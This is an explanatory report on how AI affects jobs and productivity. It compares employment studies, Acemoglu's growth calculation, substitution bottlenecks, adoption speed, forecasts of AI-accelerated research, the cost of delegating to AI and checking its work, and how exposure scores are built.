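Customer support is a good place to look for job losses, because chatbots can answer many questions without a human agent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young workers has fallen substantially in customer support and software development. Early-career jobs in customer support have declined in Denmark too, but Humlum and Vestergaard found that the decline did not differ significantly between workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that didn't. Their estimates for single occupations are imprecise, so they could have missed a moderate effect on support agents.

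### The employment studies side by side

NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* reports that in October 2025 the Yale Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found that the shares of American workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed largely steady since ChatGPT's release. The share of unemployed people coming from exposed jobs hadn't risen either. The researchers used monthly labour market data and compared this period with the arrival of personal computers and the internet, according to Workplace Insight's *Yale study finds little evidence that AI is taking people’s jobs*.

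| Study | Data | Comparison | Result | What it could have missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payrolls to June 2026 | More and less exposed occupations, by age | Exposed workers aged 22–25 are 19% short | A relative fall of about 6% among exposed workers aged 35–40 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish records to December 2024 | Adopters and non-adopters | No effect on pay, hours or young workers' share of jobs | A 2% change in pay or hours; a 4% fall in young workers' share |
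| Bergeaud and colleagues | French hires and separations since late 2022 | Exposed occupations; intensive AI users and other firms | Fewer young hires; no significant difference in firms' total employment | Cuts in hiring at firms that don't yet use AI intensively |
| Edlich and Slok | 321 US occupations, 2015–2025 | Heavy and light AI use | Slower wage growth; no detectable employment effect | Losses among young workers offset by gains among older ones |
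| *Graduating into Disruption* | New US graduates | Majors with different exposure | Employment down 5 points, earnings down 13% | Whether graduates catch up later |
| Fairlie and Wu | US household survey, summer 2026 | Older graduates; young non-graduates | No significant rise in unemployment | A rise of perhaps one or two points; graduates in worse jobs |
| Yale Budget Lab | US monthly data to 2025 | Earlier technologies | Little change in the mix of jobs | A 19% shortfall among exposed young workers |
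| European Central Bank | Survey of firms | Deep users of AI and other firms | Deep users more likely to add staff | Jobs lost to AI at firms that were growing anyway |
| New York Fed | Survey of firms using AI, August 2026 | None | 4% of service firms and 0% of manufacturers reported layoffs | Posts left empty when people quit |

The entry for Yale follows from the size of the group. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups. A 19% shortfall among them is at most

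0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19 ≈ 1%

of all employment. A change of one percentage point in the mix of jobs over several years would look like "largely steady", although it would matter a great deal to the people looking for their first job.

### Why the results can differ without any being wrong

Studies of exposure and studies of adoption measure different things. The workforce data company Revelio Labs points out in its *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) that firms may change their hiring plans before they use AI. Suppose every bank stops recruiting trainee analysts because it expects AI to do their work, but only half the banks have bought the software. Comparing analysts with nurses would show a large fall in analyst hiring, while comparing the two groups of banks would show no difference. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest hiring freezes of this kind and the state of the economy as possible reasons for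 the decline in Denmark.

Employers can also cut jobs without dismissing anyone. The New York Fed's question about layoffs omits firms that leave posts empty when people quit, and unemployment figures exclude students who stay on for another degree because there are no openings. But low hiring isn't necessarily due to AI. Both hiring and departures have slowed across the American economy since 2022, which is hardest on people who don't yet have a job. Many exposed occupations recruit people as they leave university, so a general slowdown could hit their youngest workers first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

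Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, so the effects of higher rates are easy to confuse with those of AI. Adjusting for interest rates hardly changes the ADP estimate, but the adjustment is imperfect because it uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods. Technology companies also hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, but the gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms or computer occupations.

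Remote work is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Beginners learn less from colleagues who work at home, so firms may prefer experienced staff. Using online profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to follow the same method with payroll records and still found the link. The difference may come from the data or from how each group identified junior workers.

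Work that people can do from home is also easier to move abroad. If an American company replaces 100 support agents with 80 in Manila, US records show 100 jobs lost, but the worldwide loss is only 20. AI might explain those 20, or it might have made the whole move possible by helping new agents learn faster. The ADP gap also appears in occupations that people can't easily do from home, so offshoring probably isn't the whole explanation in the United States.

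## Why can AI match people on many tasks and still change the economy slowly?

People forecast very different effects on growth from the same AI systems. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add very little, whereas Dario Amodei projects growth of 10–20% a year, according to Markus’ Academy's *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (2026), a summary of a talk by the Stanford economist Nick Bloom. Most of the reasons for expecting slow change concern how much of the economy's work AI affects, what happens to the work it can't do, and how long firms take to reorganise, rather than how intelligent AI is.

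### Acemoglu's calculation

Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, set out his method in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). It relies on Hulten's theorem, which says that when a task gets cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by roughly the task's share of the economy multiplied by the percentage saved. Acemoglu's version is

TFP gain ≈ 4.6% of tasks × 14.4% cost saving ≈ 0.66% over ten years

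According to MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, Acemoglu assumes that AI could affect 20% of tasks and that using it will be profitable for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. On these tasks, AI saves 27% of labour costs, and labour makes up 53.5% of the total cost, so the total cost falls by 14.4%.

The inputs about AI are old. The 20% is based on estimates from 2023, when GPT-4 was new. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision that assumed a firm would pay to build a separate system for each task. That figure is probably the most outdated, because one general-purpose model can now do many tasks. The 27% is the average of a 40% saving in an experiment on business writing with an early ChatGPT and a 14% gain in an early version of the customer support study.

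*The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with one based on how people use Claude. In both, AI affects work that accounts for about 18–20% of total wages. But the experiments behind Acemoglu's estimate found that AI made people 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast, while the Claude usage data suggest 9 to 12 times. The usage figures are probably too high for a national forecast, because people bring Claude the tasks it is good at and chat records don't show how long they spent checking the answers.

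Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put larger inputs into Acemoglu's formula in 2024. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, uses a similar formula for three scenarios up to 2030. The rows marked "illustration" in this table change Acemoglu's inputs one at a time, keeping each earlier change, and are not forecasts.

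| Inputs | Tasks AI could affect | Share of those done with AI | Cost saving | Labour share | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in 10 years |
| Illustration: larger saving | 20% | 23% | 60% | 53.5% | 1.5% |
| Illustration: wider use as well | 20% | 50% | 60% | 53.5% | 3.2% |
| Illustration: more tasks as well | 40% | 50% | 60% | 53.5% | 6.4% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years |
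| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 (log) | 60% | 3.2% in 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 (log) | 60% | 14.4% in 6 years |

Korinek and colleagues measure savings in logarithms, so 0.45 means a 36% fall in cost and 0.80 means a 55% fall. Each of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is at most three times Acemoglu's, but their result is about ten times as large because the differences multiply.

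Even if AI cut the labour cost of the affected tasks to zero, the formula would give only 4.6% × 53.5%, or 2.5%. The number of tasks AI spreads to matters more than how well it does each one. This helps explain why the mathematics results have had so little economic effect, since very few people are paid to prove theorems.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that Acemoglu still expected a TFP gain of only about 0.55% over the next decade. That looks too low given how much AI has improved since the experiments behind his inputs. His calculation also covers only existing tasks that become cheaper, so it leaves out new products and faster research. TFP is also only part of growth. In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, TFP rises by about 3% and GDP is 8.3% higher by 2030, largely because firms invest in more capital to do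 the automated work.

### Bottlenecks

Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes. If AI made half of all work nearly free, the result would depend on how easily firms and customers could substitute the cheap work for the rest. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 0.5 means that if one task's price rises 1% relative to another's, people use about 0.5% less of it relative to the other. At an elasticity of 0, the proportions are fixed, as with cars and steering wheels. Below 1, the tasks complement each other, so plenty of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another.

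Suppose the economy consists of n equally important tasks. Call the output of each task y₁ to yₙ, where 1 is today's level, and call the elasticity σ. Total output is then

Y = [ (y₁ʳ + y₂ʳ + … + yₙʳ) / n ]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

This is the same generalised mean that Fourati applied to the ten abilities of a well-educated adult. When σ is 0.5, r is −1, and total output is the harmonic mean of the tasks' outputs:

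Y = 1 / (average of 1/y)

Now suppose AI makes half of the tasks free, so that their output is unlimited and their 1/y falls to zero. If the people who did those tasks don't move to other work, output of the remaining tasks stays at 1, and

Y = 1 / (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) = 2

If they all move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks has twice as many workers and produces twice as much, so

Y = 1 / (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1/2) = 4

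Total output therefore only doubles or quadruples, even though output on half of the tasks is unlimited. Beyond that point, a better AI adds nothing unless it can also do some of the remaining tasks. If workers stay on their current tasks, most of the gain comes early. Raising output tenfold on half the tasks brings total output to 1.8 times its original level, and going from tenfold to unlimited brings it only to 2 times.

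The result is very sensitive to the elasticity:

| Elasticity | Total output if workers stay | Total output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 16 | 32 |
| 1 or more | No limit | No limit |

Korinek and colleagues use an elasticity of 0.5, which originally comes from an estimate for three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1, so economists can't be sure that there is a ceiling. The elasticity may also be higher over long periods, because firms can redesign a product to avoid the expensive task. Banks, for example, moved customers online instead of building a machine to do everything a branch clerk did.

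Workers may also be slow to change occupations, since a copywriter can't become an electrician in a month. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, nearly one in five workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs is unemployed in 2030.

Bottlenecks also change what people spend money on. The economist William Baumol observed that industries whose productivity grows slowly, such as live music, where a string quartet still needs four players, take up a rising share of spending because their relative prices rise. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* applies this to AI and finds that an economy can grow at a steady rate even when machines do nearly all the work, because spending shifts towards the work they don't do. The same effect can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research but some research tasks still need people.

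### Why firms adopt new technology slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will probably take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that firms build with them, and the changes that people and organisations make to use those products. Methods can advance very quickly without making people and organisations change much faster.

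AI saves little if a firm adds it to its existing procedures, and reorganising those procedures is slow. An insurer can give each claims handler an AI agent and save some typing. To save much more, it has to decide which claims the agent may settle alone, rewrite its fraud checks and find other work for the handlers.

Liability is another obstacle. If an agent pays a false claim or misses a tumour, the insurer or hospital is still responsible, so it will want a person to check the work. That checking takes time, which limits the saving however fast the agent is.

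Many agents also lack access to the information they need. It may be in an old database, in a system that privacy rules bar them from using, or in the head of someone who has worked at the company for 20 years.

Regulators in fields such as medicine and aviation often want evidence from real use, which takes time to collect. Narayanan and Kapoor think this caution is often justified. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked good in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

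The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that professionals in these fields were already using chatbots without waiting for their institutions. That is a fair point about how fast individuals adopt AI, but a doctor who asks a chatbot about a difficult case may still see the same number of patients that day. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, finds that use is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but most firms use AI only lightly or not at all.

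### The productivity J-curve

American cities got their first electric power stations in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. At first, many owners replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big productivity gains came in the 1920s, after firms had built new factories with a separate motor for each machine.

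Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity first dips and then rises. Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $10 million worth of goods a year. Ten of them then spend a year redesigning the firm's procedures around AI instead of producing goods, so output falls to $9 million. The redesign is a valuable investment, but the statistics mostly exclude it, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The next year, all 100 employees work in production and make $11 million worth of goods. Measured productivity rises by 22% that year, although the firm is only 10% more productive than it was before the redesign.

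In February, Fortune (2026) quoted Brynjolfsson's view that the United States was moving from the investment phase into a "harvest phase", though he said it would take several more periods of growth to confirm this. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Rock thinks any AI visible in the productivity figures is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is too young to show up. Carollo and colleagues also attribute the recent pickup in productivity to causes older than generative AI.

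The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI because of weak early figures. But those figures aren't evidence that a boom is coming, because an AI with no economic value could produce them too.

### The case for fast change

People who expect fast change often accept this history but think AI differs from electricity in important ways, such as how quickly it gets cheaper. Astra matched an older Claude model on coding at less than half the cost per task. Acemoglu's 23% depends on what AI costs, so it should rise as prices fall. If a person does a task for $100 and an AI needs $800 of computing, but the price of computing halves every year, the AI will cost the same as the person in three years. Falling computing prices help less when most of the cost is paying a person to check the AI's work.

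Unlike the electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, AI can also do part of the work of adopting it. An agent can read the manual for an old payroll program, write the code that connects it to other software, move the data and answer the staff's questions. Competition could also speed up adoption, because a new firm can organise itself around agents from the start and take customers from slower firms. The argument for faster adoption is strong for software and many office services, but weaker for hospitals and power companies, where a new firm needs licences and expensive buildings, and an agent still can't take legal responsibility for its mistakes.

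If AI could replace human labour broadly, growth might accelerate enormously. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) assess whether growth could become about ten times faster, as it did after the Industrial Revolution. Today, more output doesn't create more adult workers, so labour limits growth. An economy that could build AI workers could invest its output in more of them, which would produce more output. These workers could also do research, and any number of them could use a new idea at once. Doubling the workforce and its equipment would then more than double output, because there would be more ideas as well. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules out explosive growth. The economist Charles Jones, quoted by the Washington think tank AEI, makes a similar point about machines replacing all labour in both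 production and research.

A rough calculation shows how investment alone could do this. Korinek and colleagues assume about $3.50 of capital for every dollar of annual output. If the country invests 25 cents of each dollar, its capital grows by 0.25/3.5, or about 7%, and loses 5% to wear, so it grows by about 2% a year. Now suppose that machines do all the work and that a dollar's worth of machines produces a dollar of output each year. The same rate of investment then gives growth of

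25% − 5% = 20% a year

If a fully automated economy still needed $3.50 of capital per dollar of output, growth from investment would stay at 2%. Explosive growth therefore requires AI workers and robots that are cheap relative to what they produce, as well as full automation.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The most important argument for fast change is that AI may soon improve itself. Dwarkesh Patel now forecasts superintelligence by 2030 and thinks it could come as early as 2027. Early in 2026, he would have said it was at least the better part of a decade away. He had seen AI companies use their own models to speed up research, but progress in mathematics changed his mind most. Patel notes that in 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

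Patel thinks AI research is even better suited to this kind of progress. Mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs, whereas an AI company mainly wants methods that work. It can often test these automatically, for example by measuring how well a new model predicts text left out of its training data. Many useful ideas may also come from combining existing ones. Patel describes an argument by Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

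In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel concedes that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and says GPT-6 can't be his video editor. But he argues that better methods carry over to other work. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at much else. He expects automated researchers to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

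One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, objects that choosing the right measure is most of the work. Patel answers that many general measures exist, such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. His answer is incomplete, because Astra already learns new puzzle games in fewer moves than the typical person who finishes them, yet Epoch AI wouldn't have accepted any of its work without changes.

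Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that this feedback loop will be strong enough. In November, he discussed the possibility of a software-only singularity with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). In this scenario, AI keeps improving its own software on a fixed stock of chips, so quickly that perhaps ten years of progress happens in six months. Erdil put the chance of this in the next three years at 10–20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

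In Tadepalli's (2026) model, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, AI progress can sustain its own acceleration only if both the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of research it gets from each unit of computing grow quickly enough. Neither can make up for the other. Tadepalli finds that the share of tasks is probably growing fast enough, but that the growth in efficiency is borderline. AI progress sustained its own acceleration in 49% of simulations. This figure isn't directly comparable with Erdil's, which covers only three years, but it suggests that both Erdil's and Kokotajlo's views are reasonable.

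Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses how efficiency might not improve fast enough because some breakthroughs, including the transformer, help only in very large models. A company could run a million automated researchers and still have too few chips to test their best ideas at full size.

### Would an intelligence explosion mean an economic one?

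Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but think economic growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years. They regard 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Even growth of 4.7% a year would double the economy in 15 years, while 16.6% would make it ten times as large.

They argue that double-digit growth requires all of the following:

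- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending a lot on the things that AI automates.
- There are buyers for the extra output, and firms invest in producing it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents don't destroy much of the value.
- AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

If the five conditions were independent and each had a 70% chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The true figure would be higher because the conditions probably aren't independent. For example, an AI that can automate research can probably automate a lot of other work too. The condition about spending is the hardest for AI companies to influence. If AI makes films and legal advice almost free, people may spend the savings on seaside houses and care from other people, which AI can't easily supply more of.

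Moll has bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. Moll could win even if growth were extraordinary by historical standards.

### What each side assumes

Erdil thinks full automation is as likely to come before 2040 as after it. Patel's earlier interview with Erdil and Besiroglu has a section called "AGI will take another 3 decades", which suggests that Erdil has also moved his forecast earlier, though AGI and full automation may not mean the same thing.

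Patel is forecasting what AI will be able to do by 2030, while Erdil's 2040 date is for full automation, which requires AI to actually do the work. Someone could accept both dates if they expected AI to match the best experts by 2030 and firms to need another ten years to build robots and reorganise. Erdil and Patel do disagree about how much AI will speed up AI research.

AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* traces the range of economic forecasts to three questions: which work AI can automate, how much institutions slow it down, and whether AI can automate innovation. Two more questions are how much bottlenecks limit AI's effect and how well its laboratory skills carry over to ordinary work.

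| Question | Assumption behind slow change | Assumption behind fast change |
|---|---|---|
| What can AI automate soon? | Mostly desk work that is easy to check | Nearly all desk work, then physical work |
| Do the remaining tasks limit output? | Yes, because little can replace them | Not for long, because few remain or people find substitutes |
| Who does the work of adoption? | Existing firms and regulators, at their usual pace | Agents, and new firms built around them |
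| Can AI research accelerate without more chips? | No, experiments need too much computing | Yes, better software makes up for it |
| Do gains in AI research carry over to other work? | Slowly, because most work lacks clear feedback | Quickly, because learning methods are general |

People can combine views from different columns. Moll and Imas agree with Patel that AI capabilities are increasing very rapidly, but they expect people's spending and firms' investment to limit economic growth. Erdil argued in 2023 that full automation could make economic growth explosive, but he expects full automation later than Patel expects superintelligence.

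Physical work matters in several of these rows. Korinek and colleagues assume no rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why their scenarios end in 2030. Erdil predicts that by 2027 AI-controlled robots will be able to do simple jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. If that happens and the robots are cheap, there will start to be fewer tasks that only people can do outside the office too.

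## How can economic impact be measured without deciding what AGI means?

A firm or government can measure what AI is doing for it now without defining AGI, by asking what the system does, for whom, at what cost and compared with what. For example, instead of saying "AI handles our insurance claims", an insurer could report that an agent drafts decisions on small water-damage claims for a team of 12, at $65 a claim including checking, compared with $200 when a handler works alone. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived should still get the same figures.

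The comparison with what would have happened without AI is the easiest part to get wrong. If nobody would otherwise have done the work, as with some of the changes to OpenAI's chip, the benefit is the value of the result, not what a person would have charged for it.

### When delegating a task pays

Suppose a person can do a task at a cost of h. Alternatively, an AI attempts it at a cost of a, and a person checks the result at a cost of v. The checker accepts the result with probability p, and otherwise a person redoes the task from scratch. The expected cost of delegating is

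a + v + (1 − p) × h

Delegation pays when this is less than h. Subtracting (1 − p) × h from both sides gives

a + v < p × h

The break-even acceptance rate is therefore (a + v)/h. If the person's work costs $200 and the AI run costs $5, the answer depends mostly on the checking:

| Cost of checking | Break-even acceptance rate | Expected cost if the checker accepts half the results |
|---|---|---|
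| $60 | 65/200 = 32.5% | $165 |
| $150 | 155/200 = 77.5% | $255 |

The same AI with the same acceptance rate saves $35 per task in the first row and loses $55 in the second. The best acceptance rates so far range from about one in six for freelance projects to three in four for office tasks with the files supplied. At these costs, the office tasks would be worth delegating if checking costs $60, but not quite if it costs $150. The freelance projects wouldn't be worth delegating in either case.

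Cheaper AI makes little difference here. Stewart reports an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. A year of that decline would cut the cost of the $5 run to about 40 cents, but lower the break-even rate only from 32.5% to 30.2%. Halving the cost of the $60 check instead would lower it to 17.5%. AI is so useful in programming partly because automatic tests do some of the checking.

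The cost of running the model matters more for the strongest models, and Kan and colleagues say that Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. If a better model costs $50 per task instead of $5, the checker has to accept its work 22.5 percentage points more often to make up for the higher price.

The formula also assumes that a rejected result is worthless, but it often has some value. Hong and colleagues say that work below Epoch's standard can still be helpful, although a person has to find and fix each mistake. If fixing a rejected result costs $50 instead of $200, the expected cost with the $150 check and a 50% acceptance rate falls from $255 to $180, and delegating the task then saves money.

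### Errors the checker misses

So far, the checker has caught every error. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, use a more realistic model in which more effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. To include missed errors in the calculation, let m be the share of delegated tasks in which the checker accepts a wrong result, and let L be the loss each one causes. Delegation now pays when

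a + v + m × L < p × h

Suppose the AI is right 70% of the time, a $60 check catches 80% of its errors and a $150 check catches 98%. The quick check then lets through 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%, of tasks with an error, and the thorough check lets through 0.6%. If the person never makes mistakes, the expected costs are:

| Loss from each missed error | AI, no check | AI, $60 check | AI, $150 check | Person alone |
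|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | **$35** | $119 | $214 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $305 | **$173** | $220 | $200 |
| $5,000 | $1,505 | $413 | $244 | **$200** |

With the quick check, having the person do the task becomes cheaper once a missed error costs more than $1,450. The acceptance rate does not reflect this. It is 76% with the quick check and 70.6% with the thorough one, because a careless checker accepts more bad work. An employer who looks only at acceptance rates could end up rewarding poor checking.

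Counting people's mistakes can reverse the answer again. If the person gets 2% of tasks wrong and each error costs $5,000, working alone costs $300. Delegating with the thorough check costs $273, including the cost of the person's mistakes on the tasks they redo. A fair comparison therefore requires the staff's error rate, which the employer may never have measured.

Huang and colleagues show that delegation can benefit the worker while harming the employer. Suppose an employee would bear only $100 of a $5,000 loss. According to the table, the employee's cheapest choice is not to check at all, which costs the employer $1,505 per task instead of $200. In the model, a small change in someone's ability to check can also make them switch abruptly to another way of working, so there may be no gradual decline in standards for the employer to notice.

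### What to measure inside an organisation

Faster tasks don't necessarily mean that a firm produces more. Four measures would show whether anything important has changed:

- **Accepted output per worker:** finished work that a customer or manager has accepted, divided by everyone who helped produce it, including reviewers.
- **Supervision hours:** time spent instructing agents, answering their questions and reading their output.
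- **Rework:** time spent correcting AI's work, including after delivery.
- **Roles redesigned:** jobs whose main duties have changed, along with posts created or left empty.

Suppose ten people produce 100 accepted reports in a 400-hour week. With agents, they draft 160 reports in the same time, but they spend 100 of those hours on supervision and 40 on rework, and their clients accept 120 reports. Drafts rise by 60%, while accepted reports per worker rise by 20%. The rest of the gain goes to supervision and rework.

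Anthropic's study of its own staff shows how large the supervision problem can get. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the share of employees' interactive sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

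Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, lists how long one person would need to read everything their agents write in a week: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. Nobody needs to read all of it, but an engineer who spent 40 hours reading would get through less than a tenth. A firm should therefore record what share of the output people check as well as how long they spend checking.

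Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that agents spend 80% of elapsed session time waiting for people. This is a less useful measure of impact, because an idle agent may cost very little, and Hochstein points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

A job can change completely without changing headcount. One Anthropic team that used to write short pieces of text for the company's website handed this work to AI in the spring and moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles. Anthropic's customers aren't typical employers, but their experience is a good reason to count unfilled posts as well as dismissals.

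### Isolating AI's effect

People who choose to use AI often differ from those who don't. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) found that researchers who had already adopted coding agents produced more research than those who hadn't, but the adopters may have been more productive even without the agents. Anthropic therefore recruited researchers who hadn't adopted agents and gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of Claude Code. In the six months after the experiment began, these researchers launched 14% more empirical projects than a control group, but the two groups submitted or posted about the same number of papers.

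How impressive this looks depends on the measure. A new project has not yet produced a finding, though six months may be too short for an extra project to become a paper. The 14% is the effect of offering the tool, not of using it. In the control group, 35% used AI for analysis anyway, compared with 42% of the researchers who got Claude Code, so the effect on people who changed how they worked because of the offer could be considerably larger.

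A firm that can't randomise can give the tool to different teams at different times. Suppose one team gets agents in January and another in July. By the end of June, accepted output has risen 18% in the first team and 8% in the second. If output would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both teams, the agents added about 10 percentage points. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. It relies on the assumption of equal growth, which fails if a manager gives agents first to a team that is about to finish a big project. That team's output would have risen faster anyway, and the manager would wrongly credit AI with the extra growth.

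Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, applied this method to 718 firms, using data up to March 2026. They argue that firms adopted at different times largely because security checks, legal approval and pilots took longer at some than at others, which should have little to do with how fast each firm was growing. Their results for coding agents differ greatly between stages of production:

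| What Chen and Stratton measured | Effect of adopting agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +30% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Finished pieces of work and whole projects | Small and not statistically significant; more than 12% ruled out |

As far as the researchers could tell, the finished pieces of work hadn't become larger, so bigger tasks don't explain the gap. Reviews took longer, included more comments and more often led to revisions. A firm that counted only code would have reported a large gain, even though most of the extra work hadn't reached customers.

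Wilmers and colleagues followed the same Anthropic employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Permanent differences between people can't explain that rise, but the timing of adoption wasn't random, and whatever prompted it may also have raised output. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary, the study compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who didn't. Developers deleted or reverted agents' code no more often than human code.

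Randomising whole teams is usually better than randomising individuals, because new tools spread between colleagues. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that a Microsoft engineer's odds of trying an agent were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the people who shared their manager's manager already used it. If people in the comparison group borrow their colleagues' agents or scripts, the measured effect will be too small. It will be too large if the agents' extra code overwhelms reviewers shared by both groups, because this slows the comparison group down.

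### How exposure scores work and why they disagree

Few countries will run such experiments across their whole economy, so economists often start with exposure scores. Most of these use O\*NET, a US database that lists the tasks in each occupation. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues created the standard version by having GPT-4 judge whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes without reducing quality. A task scores 1 if a language model could do this by itself, ½ if it would need additional software or the ability to process images, and 0 otherwise. An occupation's score is a weighted average of its tasks' scores.

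Suppose an office worker spends 35% of the week on tasks that score 1, 35% on tasks that score ½ because they need extra software, and 30% on tasks that score 0. The occupation's score is 0.35 + 0.175 = 0.525, so it counts as exposed if "exposed" means a score above 0.5. If tasks that need extra software counted for ¼ instead, the score would be about 0.44 and the occupation would not count as exposed.

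In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) show how much this choice matters. They recalculated the standard scores with different weights and compared them with their own index, in which seven AI models rated each task using recent news and research. The table gives the number of US workers in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Weight for tasks that need extra software or vision | Standard scores | Mouchel and colleagues' index |
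|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million |
| ½ | 36.2 million | 39.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million |

A retraining programme for exposed workers could be 13 times as large under one weight as under another. Mouchel and colleagues say that no data can settle which weight is right, because the weight sets how much credit to give for software that nobody has built yet.

Scores for individual jobs depend on the rater and the information it gets. When Mouchel and colleagues adjusted the index to match Claude usage, court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) compared the scores that older and newer versions of the same model gave to public-sector roles. The correlation was 0.54 for Llama and 0.36 for Nova, both lower than the 0.68 between two current models from different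 companies. A ranking of exposed jobs can therefore change when researchers use a newer model, even if the jobs haven't changed.

Some exposure scores also measure different things. An older type rates the abilities an occupation needs instead of its tasks, and *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) warns that putting the two types on a common scale doesn't make them equivalent. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) examines which tasks AI could learn through reinforcement learning. It found the same broad relationship between its ratings and general exposure scores whichever of three AI models did the rating. Researchers who use exposure scores should say which ones they chose and whether their conclusions hold under a different weight.

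### What usage records add and miss

Usage records show what people ask AI to do. The Anthropic Economic Index matches work-related Claude traffic to O\*NET tasks, and Anthropic uses these matches to calculate each occupation's "observed exposure". A task counts only if it appears at least 100 times and its standard score is at least ½. Anthropic gives full weight to tasks that people hand over completely and half weight to those they do together with Claude, then averages across each occupation's tasks, weighted by the time spent on each.

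Because of the filter, observed exposure stays at zero for any task that GPT-4 scored 0 in 2023, however often people now use Claude for it. The measure also agrees with the standard scores partly because of how it is built, so *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* says that a hybrid score of this kind can't serve as independent evidence of adoption.

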